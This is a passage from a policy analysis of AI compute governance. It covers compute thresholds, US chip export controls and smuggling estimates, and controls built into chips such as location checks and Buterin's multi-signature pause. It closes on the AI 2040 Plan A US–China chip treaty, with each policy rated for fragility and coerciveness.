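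Other safeguards do weaken protection. Automatic approval when an agency misses its deadline would prevent officials from blocking a product by ignoring it, but it would also release dangerous models whenever the agency was short of staff. Conner suggests that Congress might be able to override a decision to restrict a model. That would check a vindictive president, but companies could then also lobby Congress for a release that the experts had refused.

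Enacting the rules as a statute would improve both ratings, because it would give officials less discretion and make the rules harder to repeal. The licence would still not apply to Chinese developers, so Amodei combines his proposal with export controls on the chips they need.

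## Export controls and compute thresholds

Another country's licensing rules can't bind a developer in Beijing, but that developer still needs chips, and the United States has restricted China's access to the best ones since October 2022. Governments can also regulate domestic developers by placing duties on anyone who trains a model with more than a set amount of compute. Both policies will become less effective if advanced AI stops needing a great deal of specialised hardware.

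### Why chips make an attractive chokepoint

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) argues that four properties make compute easier to govern than data, algorithms or trained models.

- It is detectable. A cluster for training a leading model contains tens of thousands of chips, occupies a building the size of several football fields and can use as much electricity as tens of thousands of American homes.
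- It is excludable. Whoever holds a chip can keep others from using it, whereas anyone can copy an algorithm once it is public.
- It is quantifiable. An inspector can count chips and look up how fast each one calculates.
- Its supply chain is concentrated. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes most advanced AI chips, using lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML sells. Nvidia had over 90% of the market for designing data-centre chips when the paper appeared.

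These properties are most useful before a model exists. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) notes that a leading model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run, and concludes that restricting training is much easier than containing a dangerous model afterwards. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants governments to keep the option of halting AI development.

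Sastry and colleagues concede that compute governance is fragile. Better algorithms and cheaper chips let developers build equally capable models with less hardware each year. Small specialised models can also escape these controls. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took fewer than 10²³ operations to train, about a hundredth of what GPT-4 took. Joe Biden's 2023 executive order therefore set a threshold a thousand times lower for models trained on biological sequences. A country that can't buy chips also has a strong reason to smuggle them or build its own chip industry.

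They also describe dangers that would raise the coerciveness rating. People do much of their work, reading and political organising on computers, so officials who monitor computation could learn private things about almost anyone. A government with central control over compute could use that control to suppress dissent, and large companies might try to use it against their competitors.

Their main safeguard is to exempt consumer devices and small AI clusters, and to use compute controls only against harms too large for anyone to compensate afterwards. They would also have regulators review the rules every year and let courts hear challenges. The exemption keeps compute governance mild, but it also limits how long the controls can work. They admit that risky abilities will increasingly come within reach of exempt hardware, and that society will need other defences by then.

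### How a threshold works and how it erodes

A training-compute threshold is a number of arithmetic operations. A developer can work out a training run's total from the number of chips, their speed and the length of the run. Sastry and colleagues assume that an H100, an Nvidia chip that first shipped in 2022, performs about 3 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second during training. At that rate, 10,000 H100s would reach the European Union's threshold of 10²⁵ operations in about 39 days.

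Suppose a model that can help design a biological weapon takes 10²⁶ operations to train, and a legislature sets its threshold at that number. If the compute needed for that ability falls threefold a year, a developer can reach it with 3.3 × 10²⁵ operations after one year and 1.1 × 10²⁵ after two. The threshold is then nine times too high, and the law doesn't cover a model as dangerous as the one that prompted it. In general, if the compute needed falls by a factor of g each year, a fixed threshold is too high by a factor of gᵗ after t years.

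A threefold fall is near the low end of current estimates. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) uses that rate, from a 2024 study, while Bengio and colleagues give a range of two to six. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) cites later research that found about six. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026), Anson Ho guesses ten, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between two and fifty. The highest estimate, in MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, gives extra weight to some levels of ability, and the median across all levels was 16.

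| Estimate | Yearly fall in compute needed | Threshold too high after two years | Time until ten times too high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bengio and colleagues, low end | 2× | 4 times | 40 months |
| *Mechanisms to Verify* | 3× | 9 times | 25 months |
| *From AGI to ASI* | 6× | 36 times | 15 months |
| Epoch AI, best guess | 10× | 100 times | 12 months |
| MIRI | 60× | 3,600 times | 7 months |

Ho warns that all such estimates rest on little data, partly because researchers often don't know how much compute a company used. Some of the gain may come from training on text that stronger models produced, in which case a small developer can catch up with little compute only after a large one has built a stronger model. Some improvements also help large training runs more than small ones. In experiments Ho describes, switching to the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute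 needed by a factor of 6.3 in small runs and 26 in runs thirty times larger. If that pattern is general, people with small clusters benefit less than the averages suggest.

A fixed threshold can also become too low. Bengio and colleagues report that the compute used in the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year, so a threshold that once covered only the few leading models soon covers many ordinary ones. A regulator who wants to monitor the leading models should raise the threshold over time, while one who wants to catch models with a particular dangerous ability should lower it.

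Thresholds set in dollars become outdated even faster. Vitalik Buterin criticised SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, for tying its rules to the cost of training. The bill applied mainly to models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and cost over $100 million to train. *Mechanisms to Verify* estimates that a dollar buys about 1.3 times as much computing each year. If the compute needed also falls threefold each year, a cost threshold would be about 15 times too high after two years.

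Developers can also stay below a threshold deliberately. *Beyond Training* (2026) lists four ways to do this: retraining a smaller existing model, reusing parts of other models, enlarging a model, and letting the finished model compute for longer on each question. With enough of that extra computing, an ability that would otherwise take 10²⁶ training operations might take only 10²⁴. Neither the EU's threshold nor Biden's, which has since been revoked, counted computing done after training. The researcher Sara Hooker, quoted in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), calls fixed thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk".

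Legislators could keep lowering the threshold, but each reduction would make the rule cover more people. Sastry and colleagues calculated in 2024 that renting enough chips for 10²⁶ operations would cost at least $100 million, which only large companies could pay. If the compute needed for a given ability fell threefold each year, regulators would have to lower the threshold to 10²³ in a little over six years to keep covering that ability. That much compute would have cost about $100,000 at 2024 prices, so the rule would apply to university laboratories and small firms.

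### The record of American chip controls

In October 2022 the Commerce Department restricted sales of advanced chips to China, and it tightened the rules a year later. Nvidia then designed the H20 chip to comply with the new rules. The department began requiring a licence for the H20 in April 2025 and lifted the restriction in July. China then restricted H20 imports.

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that the banned chips smuggled into China by the end of 2025 had the computing power of about 660,000 H100s, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate is roughly a third of China's AI compute and 3% of the world's.

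Epoch AI combined two calculations of how many chips had been diverted to China. The first counts chips that indictments and press reports say left legitimate supply chains, then adds an allowance for undetected cases. The second multiplies the number of sellers in China's grey market by their likely sales. Their central estimates were 530,000 and 700,000, but both depend on guesswork. Epoch assumed that between 10% and 80% of the diverted compute is detected, and many of the allegations remain unproven. In the largest case, American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of equipment, but explicitly claim only that $510 million worth reached China.

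The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, had earlier estimated that smugglers moved about 140,000 chips in 2024 (CNAS, 2025). Its range was wide, and Epoch AI based part of its method on that work, so their similar results are weak confirmation. Trade records are a more independent check. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China.

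Whether this much leakage means failure depends on what the controls are for. If the aim is to have far more compute than China, they may be helping, since Epoch AI estimates that 72% of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. If the aim is to stop anyone in China from training a dangerous model, 660,000 is far too many, since xAI, a leading American developer, had about as much computing power at the time. Chinese companies can also generally rent chips in foreign data centres without breaking American rules.

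The government itself may have opened a larger gap in the controls. On 13 January 2026 it began to allow sales to China of the H200, which calculates about as fast as an H100 but has more memory. CNAS's *Unpacking the H200 Export Policy* (2026) explains that the rule caps China's purchases of each chip at half of what American customers have bought, and that the government collects a 25% tariff. CNAS estimates that China could buy the equivalent of 890,000 H200s, which is more computing power than Epoch AI's central estimate for all the chips smugglers had brought in.

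The rule relies on customer checks to keep the chips from China's military. Exporters must certify that no prohibited organisation will have access and describe how their customers screen anyone who uses the chips remotely. CNAS considers these conditions almost unenforceable. A Chinese cloud company would have to report its own clients to Washington, although Chinese law requires companies to assist the armed forces. Front companies are another problem, since Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, probably used one to obtain nearly three million chips from TSMC. Beijing at first resisted the sales. It reportedly told customs agents that H200s were not permitted and told technology companies to avoid buying them "unless necessary".

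In March 2026 the press obtained a draft of a stricter rule, which would have required licences for large chip purchases anywhere in the world. The administration withdrew it within days, on 13 March. Fudan University's *The Trump Administration's New AI Export Review Shift* (2026) describes three tiers in the draft. Buyers of fewer than 1,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips could have used an exemption, but it would probably have required detailed checks on the customer and perhaps continued monitoring of the chips. Larger buyers would probably have needed prior approval. For more than 200,000 chips, the buyer's government would have had to give security assurances, and the buyer would have had to invest in American AI. A Chinese university has reason to portray Washington as greedy and controlling, but Saif Khan, a former Biden official, also worried that the government might use worldwide licences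 as leverage over allies.

### Huawei's limits and China's own controls

The controls on chipmaking equipment seem to have held up better than those on finished chips. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, almost twice as many as in 2025, but that they will provide less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia's output. Huawei's best chip is about half as powerful as the H100. Its manufacturing partner can't buy the most advanced lithography machines, so it can't make transistors as small as TSMC's. Huawei is also short of high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the processor. Even if it smuggled in ten times as much of this memory as China could supply in 2028, its output would be about 11% of Nvidia's.

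One of China's largest AI data centres, in Inner Mongolia, shows the effect. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates its capacity at 81,000 H100-equivalents, about 7% of that of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest. Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to stay three to four years behind Nvidia's until at least 2030. The gap could narrow sooner, since CNAS cites a Reuters report that China has apparently built a prototype advanced lithography machine.

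A large lead in chips has not produced an equally large lead in models. Huawei produces about one twenty-fifth as much computing power as Nvidia, yet the best Chinese open-weight models trailed leading closed models by only four to seven months in the AI Security Institute's hacking tests. The gap might have been smaller without the controls, and Chinese companies say a chip shortage holds them back. But a few months is a short delay for someone worried about misuse.

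On 16 October 2026, China proposed its own controls, which would restrict exports of 23 AI technologies, including some related to models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne reported that companies would need permission to deploy restricted models abroad but not to serve foreign users through a website or app. Technology that is already public would be exempt, and open-source exports would have a simpler licensing process. According to ChinaTalk, exporters must register the listed technologies in advance until a final list takes effect. China can't recall the open-weight models that already weaken American licensing, but the controls could let it withhold later ones.

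### Are chips like uranium?

Supporters of strict compute controls often draw an analogy with nuclear weapons. Uranium and chips are both hard to produce, and both require an expensive further step before they become dangerous: uranium has to be enriched, and chips have to be used to train a model. Governments track uranium from the mine onwards, and Sastry and colleagues think they could track chips from the factory in a similar way. Tracking chips should be easier in one respect, because some steps in making them depend on a single company, while each of the nuclear-related goods that exporting countries control has between 6 and 59 manufacturers.

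Sastry and colleagues also point out where the comparison with uranium fails. Chips aren't radioactive, so border guards can't detect them with the instruments they use for uranium. And anyone who downloads a model's weights can use them without the thousands of chips that trained the model, whereas a stolen bomb design still requires uranium.

The blogger who warned that strict control of AI's resources could lead to permanent authoritarian rule also objects that AI chips are harder than uranium to control without intruding on legitimate users. Uranium in large quantities has two main uses, bombs and electricity, so inspectors can make sure it goes to power stations without monitoring the people who use the electricity. AI chips have countless legitimate uses. The blogger, who helped advise the American government on chip export controls, spent months looking for a way to block only the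 dangerous uses without intruding on everyone else, and concluded that there probably wasn't one. The blogger still supports some export controls and customer checks, but thinks severe control of chips would mean monitoring all people and industries.

Sastry and colleagues reply that only a few large buyers need watching. They estimate that high-end data-centre AI chips were less than 1% of all advanced chips made in 2022, and about one in 400,000 of all chips. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's count. A cloud company can tell whether a customer is renting enough compute for a huge training run by checking the number of chips, the hours and how the chips are connected, without reading anyone's data.

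The reply is convincing as long as dangerous training takes a huge cluster. If it takes 100,000 chips today and the compute needed falls threefold a year, 16 of the same chips could do it in the same time after eight years. At Ho's tenfold rate, that would take less than four years. The strictest proposal in *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) would start regulating clusters at 16 H100s. Barnett accepts that compute-based governance would probably become infeasible if a single consumer chip were enough for dangerous training. The blogger's objection already applies to any dangerous model whose weights are public, since a small cluster can run it.

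Developers may also learn to do without large clusters. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) explains that new methods greatly reduce how much data chips must exchange during training, which could let volunteers pool their computers over the internet. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) found that the largest such projects used about 1,000 times less compute than leading models, but that their compute had been growing twentyfold a year. The author doubts that they will catch up this decade, because few people would contribute enough hardware.

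Distributed training runs don't have to match the largest centralized ones to evade a compute threshold. At its peak rate, Folding@home, a volunteer computing project that simulates proteins, could have performed about 2 × 10²⁵ operations in 100 days, twice the EU's threshold. Barnett suggests that governments could respond by monitoring smaller clusters or asking internet providers to look for suspicious traffic. Either would involve watching many people who have nothing to do with dangerous AI.

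### How the two policies rate

A fixed compute threshold rates high for fragility if it targets a particular dangerous ability, because Ho's best guess is that the threshold would be a hundred times too high after two years. It rates low for coerciveness if developers only have to report. Lowering the threshold every year could reduce fragility to medium. But coerciveness would rise to medium once the rule covered small firms and universities, and to high if officials had to search for clusters of 16 chips.

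Export controls on chips rate high for fragility, mainly because the government keeps revising them. A medium rating for coerciveness is fair because officials have wide discretion over which foreign companies can buy chips, and the withdrawn draft shows how they might use it to extract investment. The case for a lower rating is that the controls don't restrict ordinary people's computers, and Kapoor and Narayanan call them modest. Controls on chipmaking machines involve similar discretion but have lasted better, which suggests medium ratings for both fragility and coerciveness. They can't replace controls on finished chips, because a country without the machines can still import chips made elsewhere.

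CNAS proposes to reduce diversion by requiring location verification on exported chips, so that officials could check where a chip is after its sale without sending an inspector. It reports that Nvidia has begun to develop the technology.

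## Controls built into chips

The four main controls that engineers could build into AI chips are location verification, proof of what software a chip ran, limits on its use, and permission that someone must keep renewing. Unlike an export licence, all four could keep working after a chip changes hands.

| Control | What the chip does | What the authority gains | What has to be trustworthy | Status in 2026 |
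|---|---|---|---|---|
| Location check | Answers a timed signal | A rough idea of where the chip is | The chip's secret key and the servers that time the answer | A first tool covers over 100,000 Nvidia chips |
| Proof of code | Signs a fingerprint of its software | Knowledge of whether the software matches a known version | The secret key and the chip's maker | Basic features exist, but not at the security a treaty needs |
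| Usage limit | Counts its operations, or exchanges data with other chips only slowly | Confidence that nobody is using it for a huge training run | The counter or the limiter | Counters exist, but working limits don't |
| Renewable permission | Slows down or stops without a new licence | The power to stop it | The counter, the keys and whoever issues licences | Proposal only |

### Checking where a chip is

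The best-developed location check measures the delay between a server's challenge and a chip's reply, as *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) explains. The server, which is at a known place, sends the chip a challenge such as a random number. The chip replies with a digital signature, which only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check.

No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres per millisecond. If a chip's reply reaches a server 10 milliseconds after the server sends a request, the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away, because the signal had to go there and back. Shanghai is about 3,800 kilometres from Singapore, so a chip in Shanghai would need at least 25 milliseconds to answer a server in Singapore. A smuggler could delay the reply but couldn't make it arrive any sooner than that. *Location Verification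 for AI Chips*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, concludes that this method is less precise than GPS but harder to fake, and that it is precise enough to enforce export controls.

The method fails if someone extracts the secret key, because another chip in Singapore could then use it to respond in place of the one in Shanghai. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* treats this as the main security problem. A smuggler could also disconnect the chip. Officials would notice that it had stopped responding but wouldn't know where it had gone.

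*Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 study from Georgetown's CSET, therefore recommends combining timed checks with physical inspections. According to the study, these measures should give investigators leads and raise smugglers' costs, at a feasible but "non-trivial" price. The study also warns that the shortcomings have received too little attention.

In 2025, Nvidia introduced Fleet Intelligence, a tool that lets customers verify the identity and location of their chips for Commerce Department audits. On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require "neoclouds" (companies that rent out AI chips) outside the United States to use the tool. It covers more than 100,000 chips, a small number compared with Epoch AI's estimate of how many have been smuggled into China. The announcement came a day before Nvidia's chief executive was due to appear before Congress. Bloomberg saw it as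 a shift from the company's past opposition to tighter controls, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’*.

Congress may make such checks compulsory. On 26 March, the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a bill against chip smuggling (*Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act*, 2026). The approved version would give the Commerce Department a year to require a security mechanism on exported chips. The department could choose timed signals or accept on-site audits instead. In the blog post *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), Rehman, a self-described non-expert, objects that the bill specifies only "periodic" audits. Unless inspectors arrive at random or with very little notice, a smuggler can move the evidence before they get there.

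The American chip industry's trade association called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsors the bill, says Nvidia's representatives privately told him the company could meet them (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, 2026). Foster has nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not comment.

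Supporters hope to attach the bill to the annual defence bill, which nearly always passes. Huizenga's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* proposed a version that would start with a government assessment of the possible mechanisms. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) reported that on 3 December the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee backed a group of bills to restrict chip sales to China, and that committee members want those bills in the defence package too.

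### Proving what code ran

Suppose a data centre's owner says its chips are running a weather model. Each chip could compute a fingerprint of its software and sign it with its secret key. The fingerprint is a short number that changes if anyone alters even one character of the code. An inspector who had examined the weather model earlier could compare its fingerprint with the signed one. A match would show that the same program was running, without revealing the data.

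Remote attestation lets a chip prove to an inspector which program it is running. If the program is new, the inspector has to examine it before relying on that proof, and the owner may regard the program as a trade secret. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* notes that Nvidia's H100 already contains a trusted execution environment, a protected area that can keep secrets from the rest of the machine.

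Anyone who relies on the proof must also trust the company that designed the protected area, which would be difficult for a Chinese inspector checking American chips. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) says on-chip verification faces "severe, unsolved hardware security challenges". It suggests that manufacturers might address some of these by disclosing their designs in detail and letting others inspect the hardware.

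### Limiting what a chip can do

The H100 also has counters that track its arithmetic operations, memory use and power consumption. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports that engineers could adapt these counters by adding logic that enforces a licensed maximum. But it cites an assessment that on-chip mechanisms are at a low level of readiness, with no functional prototypes.

A more ambitious design, the Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantee (FlexHEG), puts a second processor beside the AI chip inside a tamper-proof case. This "guarantee processor" monitors every instruction and data transfer, so it can count operations without double-counting. Because everything passes through this one component, it is easier to protect, but an attacker needs to defeat nothing else. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that a simpler version, used only for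 location checks, would take one to two years to develop, plus a year to mass-produce and fit to existing chips.

A counter measures how much arithmetic a chip does, but not what the arithmetic is for, so it can't distinguish a cancer study from the design of a virus. It is useful for enforcing rules about the size of training runs, but does little against the misuse of small models.

Another kind of limit restricts how fast chips can exchange data, so that nobody can join thousands of them into a cluster for training a leading model. It would reveal nothing about the user, but it would become less useful as distributed training improves.

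### Permission that someone must renew

The most powerful control combines a counter with a licence. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes "offline licensing", in which each chip has a budget of operations and shuts down or slows sharply once it has used them up. An outside authority decides whether to issue the next budget.

At the rate Sastry and colleagues assume, an H100 performs about 1.8 × 10²⁰ useful operations in a week. If each licence allowed that many operations, a developer with 10,000 chips would need 10,000 new licences each week. The developer would take five and a half weeks to reach the European Union's threshold of 10²⁵ operations, so an authority that became worried in the third week could stop the run about halfway to the threshold.

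The same authority could refuse licences to a newspaper or a rival party. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests a milder version in which the authority can see how the chips are used but cannot block it. The authority could still monitor users, however, and would need some other way to stop a dangerous run.

### Buterin's pause mechanism

Vitalik Buterin wants a way to pause computing that doesn't let anyone choose whom to stop. He prefers liability rules, and offers the pause as a more "muscular" option in case liability isn't enough. The aim is to be able to cut the world's available compute by 90 to 99% for one or two years at a critical moment, to give people time to prepare. He thinks a year in "wartime mode" could achieve as much as a century of complacent work.

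Manufacturers would put a small trusted chip into industrial AI hardware but not into consumer devices. The hardware would keep running only if three major international bodies, at least one with no military ties, all signed a permission each week. The signatures would not name individual devices, so if any of the three bodies withheld its signature, all the hardware with these chips would stop.

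The bodies might still try to secretly give signatures to a favoured user during a halt. To prevent this, the hardware could require proof that the bodies had published the signatures on a blockchain, a public record that many computers keep jointly. Everyone else could then use the signatures too. The proof would be a zero-knowledge proof, which shows mathematically that a claim is true without revealing anything else.

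Buterin gives several reasons for doing this in hardware. A law ordering people to switch off their computers would probably exempt the armed forces, whereas it is hard to exempt one user from a lock that treats all devices alike. Random inspections could check that the locks are in place. The nuisance of going online every week would also discourage governments from extending the scheme to laptops. He prefers a limit that applies equally to everyone over export controls, which assume that only one side can be trusted. Plan A, a proposed US–China chip treaty, also includes a mutual power to halt.

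A halt could work only on hardware that has the lock. Suppose every new industrial chip has one from today, nobody adds locks to old chips, and the world's total compute doubles every year. Unlocked chips would provide half of total compute after one year, 10% after 3.3 years and 1% after 6.6, so the scheme would have to begin years before the crisis. A 99% cut would probably also need China's cooperation, because chips that Huawei made without locks could provide more than 1% of the world's compute.

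Better algorithms would gradually offset the effect of a halt. If the compute needed for a given ability kept falling threefold a year, developers would make up for a 90% cut in compute in about two years. At the tenfold rate that Epoch AI's Anson Ho considers most likely, it would take one year. Making up for a 99% cut would take twice as long at either rate. The real delay could be longer, since experiments also need chips and research would probably slow during a halt. Buterin calls the mechanism a temporary stopgap because he expects anything a supercomputer can do to be possible on a laptop about five years later.

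### How many signatures to require

Suppose there is a 10% chance that someone captures any one of the three bodies and controls what it signs, and that the three chances are independent. Under Buterin's rule, one captured body can force a wrongful halt by refusing to sign. The chance that at least one is captured is

1 − 0.9³ = 27.1%

Any one honest body can stop the chips, so someone would have to capture all three to keep them running. The chance of that is 0.1³, or 0.1%.

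If any two of the three signatures were enough, an attacker would have to capture two bodies to force either result. The chance of capturing at least two is 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³, or 2.8%.

| Signatures required | Someone can force a wrongful halt | Someone can keep chips running wrongly |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 3 | 0.1% | 27.1% |
| 2 of 3 | 2.8% | 2.8% |
| 3 of 3 | 27.1% | 0.1% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.9% | 0.9% |

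With three bodies, requiring more signatures to keep the chips running makes the protection less fragile but more coercive. Requiring all three makes it hard to break, but lets any one body stop the world's industrial AI. Buterin's choice to require all three makes sense if a wrongful halt is expensive but tolerable and failing to halt when necessary could be fatal. It is harder to defend if hospitals and power grids come to depend on the chips.

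Adding signers can reduce both risks, as the last row shows, but only if the signers are independent. Suppose there is also a 2% chance that one powerful government captures all three bodies at once. The chance that someone can wrongly keep chips running under the three-signature rule then rises from 0.1% to 2.1%.

If each body misses its deadline by mistake once in 1,000 weeks, the three-signature rule has a 14% chance of causing at least one accidental worldwide halt each year. Requiring only two of the three signatures lowers that chance to about one in 6,400. Signing a few weeks ahead would prevent most accidents, but would delay a deliberate halt by just as long.

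### The security record

All these controls depend on hardware containing a secret that its owner cannot read. In 2025, academic researchers defeated trusted execution environments in Intel and AMD server processors by attaching inexpensive equipment to the connection between processor and memory. Some of the attacks extracted the keys that machines use to prove what software they are running.

The manufacturers had generally not promised protection against someone with physical access to the machine. That limit is reasonable for a business that rents a server and trusts the data centre's guards, but it is a serious gap for chip controls, because the data centre's owner may be the one trying to cheat. Such an owner can work undisturbed for months and ruin a few chips while learning how to unlock the rest.

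The Clipper chip, which the American government introduced in 1993, was both coercive and fragile. It encrypted telephone calls, but two agencies each held half of every chip's key so that investigators could combine the halves and listen. In 1994 the cryptographer Matt Blaze found that the chip protected this access with a checksum that had only 65,536 possible values. A user could try values until a forgery passed, then keep the strong encryption while locking the government out. Few people bought the chip, and the government gave up on it within a few years.

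American export rules on encryption caused security problems long after the government relaxed them. For most of the 1990s, American companies could freely sell only weak encryption abroad, so many built a weaker version of their software for foreigners. The government greatly relaxed the rules in 2000, but many programs kept the weak option so that they could still communicate with old ones. In 2015 researchers showed that attackers could trick up-to-date browsers and websites into using it. A deliberate weakness in AI chips could be harder to remove, because a software update can't change a chip's circuits.

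Nvidia's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* uses the Clipper chip as its main example. The company calls a built-in switch a "gift to hackers" and compares it to a car whose dealer keeps a remote control for the parking brake. It accepts tools like a phone's remote wipe because the owner chooses to use them, though its own tracking tool is no longer optional for foreign neoclouds. Nvidia also has a commercial interest, since foreign customers may avoid chips that the US government can switch off. Part of its argument is about secret switches, whereas Buterin's lock would be public. But its warning about a single point of failure applies to any lock that is the same on every chip, because one flaw could lock or unlock them all.

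Suspicion of a hidden switch can undermine American chip controls even if no switch exists, because a government that fears one has a strong reason to buy domestic chips, which those controls wouldn't cover. China's internet regulator demanded documents about an alleged backdoor in Nvidia's H20 chip, according to CPO Magazine's *Nvidia Denies Chinese Accusations of Backdoor “Kill Switch” in AI Chips*. Nvidia denied that one existed.

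### How designers answer these problems

One answer is to rely less on the AI chip itself. Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, propose installing simple, single-purpose verification devices in data centres. The countries would also create a jointly verified data centre that could check computations without revealing private code or data. No country would have to trust a complicated chip that another had designed.

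Harack and colleagues deliberately assume difficult conditions, including fast algorithmic progress and large training runs spread over many small sites. They conclude that countries could not yet verify compliance with rules on data-centre computing, but could after about five years of serious effort. They are less confident about AI emergencies, which a pause mechanism is meant to handle. They rate detecting and responding to these as "maybe" verifiable even after those five years.

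Other designs limit what any one party can learn or do. CSET wants an independent, government-certified organisation to run the servers for location checks, to avoid conflicts of interest. Supporters of the Chip Security Act say companies would keep the location data and notify officials only if they found credible evidence of diversion or tampering. These arrangements reduce opportunities for abuse, but a later legislature could change who receives the data more easily than it could change a chip.

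### How the four controls rate

Location checks on data-centre chips rate medium for fragility. Smugglers can disconnect chips, but to fake a location they have to extract a key, and they have to repeat that work for every chip with its own key. The checks rate low for coerciveness because they reveal little about what anyone is computing and can't stop it.

Proof of code and usage limits rate high for fragility until engineers solve the hardware problems. They would rate medium for coerciveness if an authority used them only on the largest clusters, because the authority would have some discretion over which programs to allow and how much computing.

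Licences for individual chips rate high for coerciveness because a hostile government could use them to disable its opponents' computers within weeks. With today's hardware, they would also rate high for fragility because an owner who broke the lock would escape the control entirely.

Buterin's version is safer because it can't target a single newspaper or party, but it still rates high for coerciveness under the checklist. A halt would affect many people who had done nothing dangerous, the three bodies would have wide discretion, and anyone who captured one of them could stop almost all industrial AI. With today's hardware, his version would also rate high for fragility, though strong locks and regular inspections might reduce that to medium.

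Unlocked chips could also turn a universal halt into one that spares whoever holds them. Suppose a government secretly holds 5% of the world's compute in unlocked chips and captures one signer. It could then force a halt that shuts down the other 95%, leaving it the only power with industrial AI. Inspectors would therefore have to search military bases as well as commercial data centres for hidden chips.

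## A proposed US–China chip treaty

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario in which the United States and China jointly control almost all of the world's AI chips. The *AI 2040 Plan A thread* on the Effective Altruism Forum lists its authors as Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean, Brendan Halstead, Eli Lifland, Ryan Greenblatt and Daniel Kokotajlo. They call the plan a recommendation, not a prediction. In the scenario, the deal delays superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, from 2030 to 2040.

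The blog post *Total research transparency would be nice* describes the plan as basically an arms control deal, which would let both countries take time over safety without fearing that the other will race ahead. The plan combines most of the controls on chips and models described so far, and its authors have estimated how likely it is to fail.

### What the two governments would do

The treaty would start by controlling the few factories that make AI chips, according to *Introducing Plan A* (2026) by Scott Alexander, a blogger who wrote a small part of the scenario. Each factory would register with its government, admit inspectors and sell only to licensed customers, who would need permission to resell. To find chips sold before the treaty, officials would start with the giant data centres, which are hard to hide, and trace the rest through sales records. Alexander reports an estimate that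 they could find 98.5% of existing chips.

The governments would then move the chips into licensed data centres, or "whitesites", where the other country's auditors could inspect the equipment. Operators would publish basic facts, such as the size of their training runs, and would have to prove that they were running the code they claimed. Each country would still regulate its own companies. Rodriguez and Cox, who summarised an interview about the plan, estimate that verification would cost perhaps 0.1 to 1% of the price of each new data centre.

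Much of the monitoring would rely on network taps, devices that copy the data passing through a cable. Because taps sit outside the chips, neither country has to trust hardware that the other designed. Cankaya estimates in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* that tapping the links between a data centre and the outside world would cost less than 0.01% of the site's price. Tapping the much heavier traffic inside the data centre is harder.

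Companies would have to publish their research, including their training code, but could keep their models' weights private. The publication rule is meant to discourage companies from looking for better algorithms, which nobody can withdraw once people know them. A company has less reason to pay for a discovery that rivals can copy at once. Regulators would also ban the most dangerous kinds of research. After 2030, large companies in both countries could no longer train new open-weight models, although nobody would search private computers for old ones.

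Finally, Alexander's later post, *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, says the data-centre chips would eventually contain cryptographic software that let either China or the United States stop them at any time. Cruder switches would do this until the software was ready. Some Chinese data centres would be in Canada and some American ones in Mongolia, so that each country could destroy some of the other's computers if the deal broke down. The proposal's term for this is mutually assured compute destruction.

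With these controls in place, the two countries would gradually raise a shared ceiling on AI abilities. They would pause in the mid-2030s, when AI matched the best human experts, and use it to work out how to make superintelligence safe. They would also confine AI-run industry to monitored zones and cap growth in the number of robots at fourfold a year. *Plan A by AI 2040*, a mostly favourable review, expects this cap to be the hardest part to negotiate.

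### Could a country hide enough chips?

The authors' main technical worry is a secret project that reaches top-expert-dominating AI ("TED-AI"), which is at least as good as the best human experts at virtually all intellectual tasks. Assuming the two countries have already signed the deal, one author's best guesses are a chance of around 10% that this happens undetected before 2040, and more like 50% that the deal dissolves or becomes significantly degraded by then.

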